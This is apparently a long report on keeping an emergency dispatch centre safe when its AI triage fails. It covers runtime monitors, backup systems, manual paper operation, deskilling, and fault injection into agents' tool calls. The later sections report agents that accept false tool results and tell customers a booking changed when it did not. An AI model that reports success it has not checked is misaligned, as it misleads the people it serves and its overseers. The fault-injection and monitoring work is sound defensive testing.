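The easiest numerical example is a vehicle driving at a wall. Suppose a rover travels at 3 metres per second, its monitor runs every 0.1 seconds, and its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second. The simple controller only brakes. From speed $v$ with braking $a$, the rover needs $v^2/2a$ to stop, which is $9/4 = 2.25$ metres. At full speed, it travels 0.3 metres between monitor checks.

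When the rover is 2.6 metres from the wall, the monitor predicts that it will be 2.3 metres away after the next step. That leaves enough room to stop, so the AI keeps control. At 2.3 metres, the monitor predicts 2.0, which is too close, so the simple controller brakes at once and the rover stops 5 centimetres short of the wall. A monitor that checked only the current position would have allowed another step at 2.3 metres. The rover would then have started braking at 2.0 metres and hit the wall at 1 metre per second.

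The guarantee holds only if the braking figure is accurate. On a slippery floor that cut braking to 1.5, the rover would hit the wall at about 1.4 metres per second even if the monitor switched at the right moment. Nesti and colleagues had this problem in their corridor, where the wheels slid, and set their speed limits by experiment.

An experiment with a delivery robot shows how much a real machine can differ from its model. The robot had to stay within a metre of its path. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) calculated the recoverable regions in advance, then injected faults into the main controller. In 4,000 simulated runs with ideal physics, they reversed its steering for three seconds, and a monitor that looked one step (0.05 seconds) ahead kept the robot within 0.98 metres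 of the path every time. On the real robot, a one-step monitor let it stray 5 to 11 metres. A more realistic simulation suggested that ten steps would be enough, but with ten the real robot still broke the limit three times. Only 15 steps (0.75 seconds) kept it within the limit in every set-up.

Looking further ahead makes the monitor switch earlier, so the AI controls the robot for less of the time. This reduction was small when the team had a neural network, trained on recordings of human driving, steer the robot around an urban track with a look-ahead of 12 steps. Excluding the start and finish, the backup took over three times in three runs, for about a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. Three runs provide little evidence about rare faults, but they suggest that a learned controller can do most of the driving under this kind of supervision.

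Besides proof of the simple controller's logic, Sha requires proof that faults in the AI cannot corrupt the simple controller or the switching software, and that the simple controller always runs on time. Nesti and colleagues isolated the two sides in separate virtual machines on one circuit board. When they simulated an attacker who doubled the network's speed commands, the safe side still kept the rover within its limits. But both sides rely on the same board and laser range-finder, so a fault in either device could make the safeguard fail.

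### What a dispatch centre can take from the design

The backup doesn't have to do everything the AI does. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this difference as fundamental to simplex. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has complex normal flight software and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the older laws can handle. An older language model isn't this kind of backup because, although staff may be used to it, it is no easier to verify than the new one.

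Call triage has no equations of motion, and no quick check can show whether a caller has been given the right priority, but the centre can calculate whether its staff could take over. Suppose six call-takers are all busy and calls last two minutes on average, so one of them becomes free about every 20 seconds. If the AI stops, the callers it was talking to join the queue, and the third in line waits about a minute. If the agreed limit is a minute, the recoverable region is at most three calls, counting both those the AI is handling and those already waiting. If a heartbeat takes 30 seconds to reveal the fault, only 30 seconds remain, and the maximum falls to one call.

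Suppose instead that the AI stopped while holding 20 calls about a single car crash. Someone who then rang about a heart attack would join the queue behind them and wait about seven minutes. Limiting the AI to one call at a time would prevent this, but would also make it almost useless. The centre would do better to put the keypad menu between the AI and the staff, or to send the returning crash callers to a separate queue that doesn't delay anyone else. Either way, it has to base the AI's call limit on how many calls the fallback can handle.

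### Common-cause failure

A backup adds little protection if the same cause can stop both it and the main system. Suppose each is down 1% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both are down at once 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If one failure in ten hits both, that rises to about nine and a half hours a year.

The failure of the UK's flight-planning system on 28 August 2023 is a clear example, although the system contained no AI. NATS, which runs air traffic control over the UK, used the system to extract the UK part of each flight's route and pass it to controllers. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) reconstructs what happened when the system received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

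The software first found the point where the aircraft would enter UK airspace, then looked for the point where it would leave. It rejected two candidates because they were missing from the airline's original plan, and chose a third, coded DVL. On this part of the route, DVL stood for Deauville in France, but in the original plan it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The aircraft therefore appeared to leave UK airspace long before entering it. The software treated the plan as corrupt and disconnected itself, as designed, to keep bad data away from controllers.

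The secondary system took over immediately, processed the same plan and disconnected itself for the same reason. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds of the plan's arrival. They were in separate rooms, with separate power supplies and data feeds, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware. NATS and the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, told the review panel that the secondary system was mainly meant for hardware and connection failures, and it would probably have handled those well. FirstEnergy's standby server in 2003 had the same limitation, since it took over an alarm program that had already stalled.

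The faulty plan also stayed at the front of the queue. Each time engineers reconnected the system, it received the plan and stopped again. They didn't call the manufacturer for more than four hours. The manufacturer estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes.

Meanwhile, NATS could only enter flight plans by hand. Staff had seven terminals and could process about 60 plans an hour, compared with 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour. NATS therefore restricted flights, at one point to 30 an hour. The panel found no reports of safety incidents directly caused by the failure, but the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers and others and probably cost £75 million to £100 million in total. NATS could keep the service safe by reducing demand to what the fallback could handle, but an emergency dispatch centre can't reduce the number of emergencies.

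One remedy would have been to run different software on the backup. NATS already does this for radar and for radio contact with aircraft, but it told the panel that the main obstacle elsewhere is the cost of development and safety checks. A cheaper remedy is to quarantine any input that stops the main system. NATS objected that the software couldn't tell whether one plan was bad or many, and the manufacturer objected that losing a plan could corrupt later updates to it. The panel still concluded that the design should have dealt better with such data, for example by quarantining it. The panel has the stronger case, because the alternative was to lose every plan at once. The case is stronger still in a dispatch centre, where a person can answer a call that software can't process, so a call that crashes the AI should go to a person and never to the standby.

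In years of normal operation, the system had processed more than 15 million flight plans without encountering this combination. NATS had specified that the software must handle duplicate codes, but the programmers left out the necessary logic and acceptance tests didn't reveal the omission. To find this kind of fault, a tester has to feed the same difficult input to the main system and the backup, because switching off the main system would show only that the backup starts.

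### The argument against fallback

Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* explains why the company's engineers almost never build a backup that works differently from the main system, even though that is the natural response to a common-cause failure. The article, by Jacob Gabrielson, uses "fallback" only for a different way of getting the same result, so running another copy of the same system doesn't count.

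His main example is an outage of Amazon's retail website in about 2001. A new feature displayed delivery times. The central database couldn't handle so many requests, so each web server looked up the times in a cache, a local store of recent answers. If a cache failed, its server queried the database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, every server queried the database, and the database locked up. Pages failed to load, although they could have loaded without delivery times. Amazon's warehouses worldwide used the same database, so they stopped too.

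Gabrielson argues from such cases that engineers rarely see a fallback run, so its bugs can stay hidden for years, and by then the people who wrote it may have forgotten how it works. He adds that fallbacks are hard to test realistically because they start only when other things are already going wrong. In the 2001 case, simulating the failure of one cache would have revealed nothing. The fallback also adds load at the worst moment. He also asks why engineers wouldn't use the fallback all the time if it is more reliable than the main system.

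He prefers to spend the effort on making the main system more reliable. When a second method is necessary, Amazon keeps both running and uses answers from each, so that a fault in either shows up during normal operation. Amazon also sends data out before it is needed. For example, its cloud servers hold login credentials that stay valid for many hours, so the servers can keep working if the service that issues the credentials is interrupted. A dispatch centre could store the accident list on the triage computer in the same way, although a list of live crashes goes out of date within minutes.

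In Sha's design, the simple controller is more reliable but less capable, so it makes sense to use the complex one whenever the simple one could still recover. By contrast, the database used as the fallback in 2001 was no simpler than the caches and could not carry their load, and nothing checked its capacity before the servers switched to it.

Some services also have no equivalent standby that they could keep running. NATS estimated that it would need about 200 extra staff, working around the clock for the busiest seven months of the year, to process 80% of the normal volume of flight plans by hand. That would cost £10.75 million a year and, according to NATS, lead to more errors. The panel agreed that this wasn't justified. Amazon itself accepts that an airport whose display boards fail must write gate numbers on whiteboards, even if that works badly. An emergency call centre needs a fallback,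 even a poor one, because it can't return an error and let the caller try again as an online shop can.

Amazon holds that most testing should happen during ordinary operation. The example centre could send one crash call in twenty to the keypad menu every day, and would soon learn if the menu had stopped working. It could also run each backup model silently on every call and compare the answers, without exposing any caller to a weaker system. But a silent model never takes control, so the centre would still have to test switching to it. Sending the menu one call in twenty also reveals little about how it would handle all of them at once, and the 2001 fallback failed because its full load arrived at once.

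If the fallback can't be equivalent, the centre has to test it deliberately under the worst conditions it was designed for. Testers could stop the AI in a copy of the system while it holds its maximum number of calls and every call-taker is busy, then measure how long the last caller waits. They should repeat the test with an out-of-date accident list to check that the phone system skips the fallbacks that depend on the list.

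The same argument applies when the fallback is a person. In New Orleans, call-takers still answer most emergency calls themselves, so the human fallback is in constant use, much as Gabrielson recommends. In a centre where AI sorted every call, the human fallback would rarely be used.

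## Handing the work to people

In manual mode, people run the service with non-AI tools, if necessary just paper, maps and radio. A dispatch centre needs this mode when every automatic backup has failed or shares the AI's fault. It works only if enough people are on shift and can still do the job without AI.

### Manual mode in Denver

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* links it to service disruptions at 759 US hospitals. Denver Health, whose paramedic dispatchers handle the city's ambulance calls, also lost its computers. According to CBS News' *Denver Paramedic Dispatchers prove to be resourceful during system outages* (2024), the dispatchers wrote each call on a paper intake form, and runners carried the forms to the service that had to respond.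 The dispatchers also moved a magnet for each ambulance on a map of the city that shows the posts where ambulances wait.

The map takes about two minutes to set up. Lieutenant Josh DeBell told CBS News that his team practises "very regularly" and that the public should not notice a difference when the systems are down. This is the department's own judgement, with no waiting times to support it. The load was also modest compared with that of a big 911 centre, as Denver Health's busiest day on record brought 500 calls, or about 21 an hour.

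A centre that loses only its AI is better off than Denver was, because its dispatch software still lists the open incidents and staff can type into it. It needs paper when a wider fault, such as a network outage, stops the dispatch software too.

### How many dispatchers manual mode needs

Suppose 60 calls an hour reach the example centre. The AI deals with 24 of them, and three dispatchers, who also answer the phones, can each handle 15 an hour. They have room for 45 calls and receive 36. Then a network fault stops the AI and the dispatch software together. All 60 calls go to people, and paper slows each dispatcher to 12 an hour. If $\lambda$ calls arrive each hour and $n$ dispatchers handle $\mu$ each, the number of callers waiting after $t$ hours is

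$$Q(t) = (\lambda - n\mu)\,t$$

After two hours, $(60 - 3 \times 12) \times 2 = 48$ callers are waiting. Someone who rings then will wait 80 minutes if the centre answers calls in order. In practice many callers would hang up and ring again, which would make the queue harder to measure without shortening it.

| Situation | Dispatchers | Calls they can handle per hour | Calls reaching them per hour | Waiting after two hours |
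|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on | 3 | 45 | 36 | 0 |
| AI off, dispatch software working | 3 | 45 | 60 | 30 |
| AI off, paper | 3 | 36 | 60 | 48 |
| AI off, paper | 5 | 60 | 60 | 0, with no room to recover |
| AI off, paper | 6 | 72 | 60 | 0 |

Five dispatchers can handle calls only as fast as they arrive, so they would never clear a backlog from the first minutes, and the centre needs six. Six is a minimum because calls come in bunches. Erlang C, the standard formula for telephone queues, allows for this by assuming that calls arrive at random and vary in length. It gives an average wait of about three minutes with six dispatchers working on paper, 49 seconds with seven and 17 seconds with eight. The same formula gives an average wait of over four minutes with the three dispatchers on a normal day, so a real centre would start with more people than the one in this example.

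The requirement grows quickly as the AI takes on more work. If the AI handles a share $a$ of the calls, and people in manual mode work at a fraction $s$ of their usual speed, then

$$\frac{\text{staff time needed with the AI off}}{\text{staff time needed with the AI on}} = \frac{1}{(1-a)\,s}$$

In the example, $a$ is 0.4 and $s$ is 12/15, or 0.8, so the work needs about twice as much staff time. If the AI took 80% of the calls, the work would need more than six times as much. A centre that cuts its staff to match the AI's share therefore removes its fallback, and could do so without anyone deciding to.

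Ordinary automation already does more work in some hospital laboratories than people could take over. *Continuing Patient Care during Electronic Health Record Downtime* (Larsen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) is a study of two hospitals on the US East Coast after a ransomware attack in 2016. All systems were down for about 48 hours, and IT staff restored them one by one over the next 48. One laboratory could process about 6,000 tests an hour, of which 15% needed a person. Without automation, staff would have had nearly seven times as many tests to handle by hand. The interviewed staff considered it physically impossible to employ enough people for that.

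### What can wait

If the centre can't add people, it has to reduce the work. It can shed some calls, so that nobody ever deals with them, and defer others. Repeat reports of a known car crash are the easiest to shed, since a recorded message can tell callers that help is on its way. Staff can call back later about a stolen bicycle. The centre can also postpone typing up records and reviewing old calls. It still has to answer emergency calls, send help and keep track of the crews without delay.

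Even if the centre shed the AI's whole share of the work, three dispatchers working on paper would still receive 36 calls an hour, the most they could handle, so they would never catch up after a busy spell. The centre also has to give up some of the work that people were doing.

The centre also has to recognise which calls can wait, and that may have been the AI's job. Calls to a separate non-emergency number are already sorted. On the emergency line, a dispatcher could spend 20 seconds asking each caller whether anyone is in danger. Sixty checks an hour take 20 minutes of staff time, which leaves the three dispatchers 160 minutes, enough to handle 32 calls fully. The centre can keep up with the emergencies if no more than 32 of the 60 calls are urgent.

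The other 28 callers each hour have to be called back, so a two-hour outage leaves 56 people waiting. Once the AI is working again, the three dispatchers have time for nine extra calls an hour between them, so they would need over six hours to reach everyone. During that time, someone should check the list for callers whose situation has got worse.

The people who send requests can reduce demand too, but only if they are told how the outage affects the service. In the hospitals Larsen and colleagues studied, doctors and nurses kept ordering the full range of tests and overloaded the laboratory. Many of them knew the laboratory was affected but did not realise that its staff were doing every step by hand. A dispatch centre should immediately tell police, hospitals and burglar alarm operators that it can take only urgent requests.

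Staff who take over a failed system's work are not always overloaded. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* reports that losing the record system substantially increased workload, but its effect on crowding varied. Differences in preparedness seem the most likely explanation, but the study was observational and couldn't establish this.

### What people lack when they take over

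A person who takes over from an AI mid-shift first needs to know the current situation. Normally, the dispatch screen shows which ambulances are free and which callers are still waiting. Denver's map starts without this information, so dispatchers have to supply it from memory or by radioing crews. Radioing 20 ambulances that are out, at 15 seconds per call, takes five minutes, more than twice as long as setting up the board.

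Supervisors have the same problem. A charge nurse, who runs a hospital ward for a shift, normally follows every patient through the electronic record. During the downtime, the charge nurses in the study by Larsen and colleagues had to trust that each floor nurse was doing the job correctly, because they had neither the means nor the time to check. A dispatch supervisor without a screen would depend on people calling out across the room, so it makes sense to have one person do nothing but keep track of the overall situation.

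Some information may exist only in the AI's output. If the AI has linked eight calls to one crash, a dispatcher who takes over sees eight incidents and may send eight crews. A translated address may also be lost if nobody wrote it down. To guard against this, the centre can print a one-page summary of open incidents and crew positions every ten minutes. The summary must come from the dispatch system and list the original calls, or it will repeat whatever mistake made people distrust the AI.

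Copying information by hand adds errors. After an unplanned outage in critical care at King's College Hospital in London, Mehta, Sloss and colleagues (2019, *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine*) compared the paper drug charts with the electronic prescriptions for 47 patients. They found 26 medication errors and one missing allergy, although pharmacists had double-checked some of the charts. A dispatcher could similarly swap two digits in a house number. Reading each address back to the caller would catch many of these errors, but it would add a few seconds to every call while the queue is growing.

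Staff may also lack a procedure they can follow. In a database of about 80,000 patient safety reports, researchers found 76 that explicitly described an event during record-system downtime. In 46% of these, staff had no downtime procedure or did not follow it. Only 27.6% described a procedure that staff carried out successfully. These shares probably make hospitals look worse than they are, because people rarely file safety reports when the paper forms work. Still, they show that having a procedure on file is weak evidence that staff will use it.

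The interviews by Larsen and colleagues suggest why. Nurses said they had received no formal training for downtime and relied on senior colleagues who had worked before electronic records, and who then had to teach everyone else while doing their own work. Some staff remembered only part of a procedure and made up the rest, which caused more trouble when the next shift took over. Outdated copies of the instructions lay beside the current ones. The hospitals nonetheless complied with the relevant regulations. The laboratory had taken part in some drills without its IT system, but the emergency department had never run a comprehensive drill.

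Dependence on senior staff becomes a bigger problem over time, because the nurses who remember working on paper and the dispatchers who worked before AI triage will retire. A centre can write down what they know before they leave, but younger dispatchers will also need practice.

### Whether people lose the skill

People who rarely do a task without help may become worse at it, which researchers call deskilling. The best-known evidence of this with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses records from four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The AI was on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could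 compare unassisted examinations from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after.

The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years in practice. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

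The study was observational, and the clinics changed in other ways. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), argued that the fall could have happened because doctors were tired or hurried. He also doubted that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead.

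Doctors in the study found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with the AI on, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI, which supports the critics. Heavier workloads or a different mix of patients would lower the detection rate with or without AI. Lost skill could also bring the rate with AI below the earlier one, but only if it outweighed the AI's help. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline, but they had no measure of how rushed the doctors were.

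A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the rate went from 28.3% to 26.7% with AI, and was 27.2% after it was removed. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, that last rate was no better than their starting rate.

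Both results can be right, because the doctors in Poland were still using AI on other days, whereas in Norway the AI had been permanently removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once the AI is removed. Their trial was also too small to exclude a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from about 23% (a fall) to about 31% (a rise), so a drop almost as large as the Polish one remains possible.

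The Polish arrangement is more relevant to a dispatch centre, because an AI outage would interrupt daily AI use and call-takers wouldn't have weeks to readjust. If people perform worse without the AI out of habit, such as looking less carefully because it usually catches things, a reminder and a few AI-off shifts might be enough. Lost skill would need retraining. The colonoscopy studies can't distinguish habit from lost skill.

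Aviation has a longer record of handing automated work back to people. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots still steered well when flying by hand from the basic instruments. They left their assigned course in one of 48 cases on the way to the airport, although they missed more target speeds and altitudes than with the autopilot. Only two of the 16 ever practised flying this way in their regular flying.

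Pilots did less well on thinking tasks. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display, working out the next navigation step and noticing failed instruments. When they navigated without the flight computer, they broke the altitude limit in five of 32 cases, by an average of 4,686 feet. Stephen Casner told Inside Science that a pilot without the display has to "build that picture, rely on it, and update it".

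Attention seems to matter as well as practice. About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked the pilots what they were thinking about. On autopilot, they were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew by hand from the basic instruments. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more under automation tended to do worse on the thinking tasks. But the study had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so it can't show how much skill they had lost.

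Steering skill may be less durable than the results from those 16 pilots suggest. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual landing approach. Long-haul pilots, who fly only a few times a month, did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did, which is a concern for a centre that relies on its veterans. Pilots also overestimate their own skill. In Gillen's *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), the 30 pilots tested believed they had kept a high level of skill, but their performance on all five basic manoeuvres fell below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate.

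None of these studies followed call-takers, so the claim that AI triage will erode their skill is still conjecture, and nobody knows how fast it would happen. The comparison with pilots is partly reasonable, because a dispatcher with a paper map has to remember where the crews are and what comes next, which is more like navigating a plane than steering it. But a pilot on autopilot may do little for hours, while call-takers keep practising unless the AI ranks every call and they only confirm its choice.

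A centre that is about to introduce AI can test whether its call-takers are losing skill by having them prioritise recorded calls with known answers before the AI arrives, then repeating the exercise every few months with the AI hidden. As with the AI's own test calls, about 67 answers would usually be enough to detect a fall from 95% correct to 85%. Twenty call-takers could provide these by prioritising four calls each. A centre that already has AI can no longer measure how accurate its call-takers were before, but it can compare those who use the AI every day with those who use it less.

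### Time to safe manual control

The time to safe manual control starts when the AI stops doing its job properly, even if nobody has noticed yet, and ends when people are running the service within its safety limits. To measure it, a centre has to define both points in advance. The organisers of a planned failure know exactly when it started, but after a real silent failure the centre has to work out the start from its records.

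The clock stops when the service meets every limit and goes on meeting them for a set period, say 30 minutes. For the example centre, the limits could be these:

- Every emergency caller reaches a person within the agreed number of seconds.
- The map agrees with what each crew reports by radio.
- Every open incident has a paper form and a named dispatcher.

Setting up the map takes two minutes, a small part of the time needed to reach safe manual control. Suppose 60 calls arrive an hour, the centre's three dispatchers switch to paper, and three more arrive after half an hour. By then 12 callers are waiting. Six dispatchers can handle 72 calls an hour, so the queue shrinks by 12 an hour and is gone after another hour. The centre reaches safe manual control 90 minutes after the switch to paper.

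With these numbers, each minute of delay before the extra dispatchers start adds three minutes to the total. The proposal on human fallback in chemical plants gives 30 minutes as an example of a target. To meet that target, the centre would need the three extra people at their desks within ten minutes of losing the AI, including the time it takes to notice the failure. People on call at home would arrive too late, so the three would have to be in the building already, perhaps as trainers or administrators who have kept up their dispatch skills.

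Delays are harder to measure when staff work on paper, because paper records have no automatic time stamps. Larsen and colleagues found that laboratory tests took 62% longer during the downtime, an average delay of 20 minutes. They measured only up to when the machine printed the result, because staff had rarely written down when the doctor received it, even though the procedure required this. Interviewees said the real delays ran to several hours. One hospital's paper records were too incomplete to analyse. In a drill, the centre should therefore assign someone solely to record times.

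The hour of the test matters just as much. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a planned 90-minute outage at a hospital with 1,936 inpatients. Staff had advance notice and used an emergency prescription program. Orders took an average of 18 minutes and 40 seconds from issue to completion, but the outage began at 2 a.m. and staff had only 22 orders to handle.

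Reaching safe manual control is also easier than maintaining it. Six dispatchers who clear the queue by lunchtime still need replacements in the evening, and a centre that has called in its trainers and administrators may have no reserve left. For this reason, the chemical-plant proposal calls for operators to show that they can run without AI for 72 hours.

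## Injecting faults in a test environment

A dispatch centre can practise working without AI only a few times a year, because each practice takes staff it can barely spare. Rehearsing software faults takes far less staff time, because engineers can inject them into a copy of the triage system overnight once they have decided exactly what to break.

### The fault model

A fault model is the list of faults that a test covers. For each one, it sets where the fault enters, what kind of fault it is and how long it lasts. In the example centre, engineers can inject a fault in four places:

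- Input data, such as the sound of the call or the list of live accidents.
- The model, by altering the text it produces.
- Tool calls, the requests that the AI sends to other software, such as an address lookup.
- Messages between agents, if one AI agent transcribes the call, another sets its priority and a third writes the summary.

The table shows five kinds of fault, using the address lookup as an example.

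| Kind of fault | What the AI receives from the lookup |
|---|---|
| Explicit error | A message that the service is unavailable |
| Delay | The right address, 30 seconds late |
| No reply | Nothing at all |
| Malformed answer | A number where the street name should be |
| Plausible wrong answer | A real street, but not the caller's |

Error handling, timeouts and format checks catch the first four kinds, but a real street in the right town passes them all.

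A permanent fault lasts until someone repairs it, a transient fault clears up by itself, and an intermittent one comes and goes. A fault's duration determines whether retrying helps. Suppose an intermittent fault makes three in ten lookups fail. If the failures are unrelated, three attempts will all fail only 2.7% of the time, but real intermittent faults tend to come in bursts, which makes retrying less effective. If the fault is permanent, the caller waits half a minute for three ten-second attempts that all fail.

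Four places, five kinds of fault and three durations give 60 combinations. A centre that can't test them all should start with plausible wrong answers, because its other safeguards are weakest against them.

### One call with a wrong street

Suppose a caller reports that a man has collapsed at the pharmacy by the bus station, and the AI requests the address from the lookup tool. The injector is a small program that passes messages between the AI and the tool. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) built MCP-Injector for such tests and describe it in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*. It works in four steps, which would run as follows in the dispatch centre.

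1. Observe. The injector reads the request, including the name of the tool and the place the AI wants to find.
2. Decide. It checks whether this tool is a target and whether a fault is already active. If not, it draws one at random. The random numbers start from a fixed seed, so the same sequence of requests will get the same faults in a later test.
3. Act. It forwards the request to the real lookup, which returns "12 Mill Street". The injector changes this to "12 Hill Street" and passes it to the AI. To imitate a missing reply, it would hold the request and return nothing.
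4. Record. It logs the fault, and the testers should make sure that the log includes the true address, the false one and the time.

The testers then follow the call to check whether the AI compared Hill Street with the caller's phone location, whether it read the address back, and whether the wrong street reached the dispatch screen. If the fault is transient, a second lookup returns Mill Street, and the testers can see how the AI handles two different answers.

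The wrong answers MCP-Injector generates are cruder than this one. It replaces about a third of the words in a reply with random values, so an altered address would often contain a street that doesn't exist. The centre should write its own rule that picks a real street nearby.

Testers also need a control run, in which the same call passes through the injector unaltered. Otherwise they could mistake a problem caused by the injector for an effect of the fault. Iannillo and colleagues ran this control and found that the injector had no significant effect on the quality of the results. They estimated that it added 0.1 to 0.5 seconds to each tool call.

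### What happened when agents' tools failed

MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI agents to tools. To choose a realistic mix of faults, Iannillo and colleagues collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source projects that offer such tools, then used a language model to sort them. Most threads described no failure, but 13,824 described one clearly enough to use. Of these failures, 71% were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed answers, and 10% were delays or missing replies. Permanent faults accounted for 91% of the failures.

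The researchers then gave agents 25 tasks, such as converting units or finding information about national parks. They used two open models from the same family, gpt-oss-20B and the larger gpt-oss-120B, in three agent frameworks (software that connects a model to its tools). Each combination of task, model and framework ran three times without the injector, three times with the injector passing everything through, and three times with faults. There were 1,350 runs in total, 450 of them with faults.

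Another language model scored the results. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23, but the share of runs that finished with some kind of answer fell only from 98% to 93%. A dispatch centre that monitored only whether the AI finished each call would have noticed little change.

That fall partly measures how much each task depended on its tools. In by far the most common fault, every tool returned an error from the first call to the end of the run, and no agent can look up live data under those conditions, however well designed. Scores dropped by 97% on a task about trends in computer games, which needed live data, and by 19% on unit conversion, which a model can do from memory. On the other hand, 55 of the 450 runs received no fault, mostly because the agent never called a tool or was assigned an intermittent fault that never occurred. Excluding those runs raises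 the overall drop from 60% to 67%.

The scoring also penalised some behaviour that a dispatch centre would want. One agent reported that it couldn't use its map tool and offered to try another approach, and it scored zero on every measure. Another did its unit conversions without calling any tool and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. A dispatch AI that can't find an address should hand the call to a person, since supplying an address from memory is dangerous. The centre therefore needs its own scoring that counts a quick handover as a success.

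The larger model tolerated faults no better than the smaller one. It kept about the same share of its fault-free score and finished slightly fewer runs (91.1% compared with 95.6%), though about half of that gap existed without any faults. This is weak evidence about model size in general, because the results are uncertain enough that either model could be substantially better at tolerating faults, and both models come from one family. It would also be surprising if a larger model did much better when none of the tools worked.

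A dispatch centre can learn more from how the agents reacted to errors. The researchers read samples of some agents' written reasoning and found none in which the agent worked out whether a fault was permanent or temporary. Agents often assumed they had phrased the request badly and tried again with small changes. One called the same failing tool 12 more times in a row. A caller would be waiting during these retries, so the centre should limit them in ordinary software instead of leaving the decision to the model.

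Iannillo and colleagues warn that their fault mix over-represents permanent faults. Developers report problems they can reproduce, and few people report a timeout that disappeared on the second attempt. The researchers cite a study of 520 software faults from space missions, in which 61% were reproducible. This supports the idea that most faults are permanent, but 61% is far below the 91% in their mix. The injector reduced the share of other faults further, because an intermittent fault had at most a 10% chance of striking on each call and the median run made only two calls. Only nine of the 1,905 faults that struck were transient or intermittent, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about faults that a retry would fix.

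### Whether the AI saw the contrary evidence in time

Suppose the centre injects wrong streets into 100 test calls, and the AI uses the false address in 70 of them even though the location of the caller's phone points to a different street. If the AI had not received the phone's location before it used the address, the centre cannot conclude that the AI ignores that location.

To measure how much this matters, He, Dong and colleagues (2026, *SSCBench*) injected four kinds of false information into simulated airline and retail service desks and recorded 1,191 faulted runs by agents based on five models. In the most revealing fault, the agent requested a change to a flight booking and the system reported success, but the booking did not change. The agent could have discovered this by opening the booking.

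The main analysis covers 141 runs with this fault. The agent accepted the false report in 101 of them, for example by telling the customer that the flight had changed. Readers can use the published rates to divide the runs by when the agent saw the unchanged booking.

| When the agent saw the unchanged booking | Runs | Runs in which it accepted the false report |
|---|---|---|
| Before it first used the report | 57 | 17 |
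| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |
| Total | 141 | 101 |

The agent accepted the false report and saw contrary evidence at some point in 44 runs, but it saw the evidence before accepting the report in only 17 of them. The overall acceptance rate of 72% is a fair measure of how often the fault spread, but it provides little information about how agents treat contrary evidence, because most agents that accepted the report hadn't yet seen any. When agents saw the evidence first, the acceptance rate was 30%. This doesn't prove that seeing the evidence lowered the rate, since agents that open the booking first may also be more careful in other ways.

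The same test can measure different weaknesses in different models. DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted the false report in all 30 runs, but it never saw the unchanged booking, so the test doesn't show how it would have responded to it. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the booking in time in all 29 runs and accepted the false report once.

The remedies differ too. If the AI fails to check, the centre can make the check automatic, for example by sending the phone's location with every address the AI looks up. If the AI sees the right location and still uses the wrong street, more information won't help, and a person has to confirm the address. He and colleagues found that small prompts can have large effects. When they removed a cue to read the booking back, the agent did so in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and it accepted the false report in all 115, up from 76.

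Timing also affects what counts as a recovery. In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence arrived late, the agent no longer stood by the false report at the end. An airline customer loses little if the correction comes a minute late, but by then an ambulance may already be on its way to Hill Street. The dispatch test should record both when the AI first used the wrong address and whether it later corrected it.

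This requires people to read at least a sample of the test calls. He and colleagues tried several automatic methods of finding the step where the agent first relied on the false information, and the best found the exact step in 45 of 88 runs.

### Lost and incomplete messages

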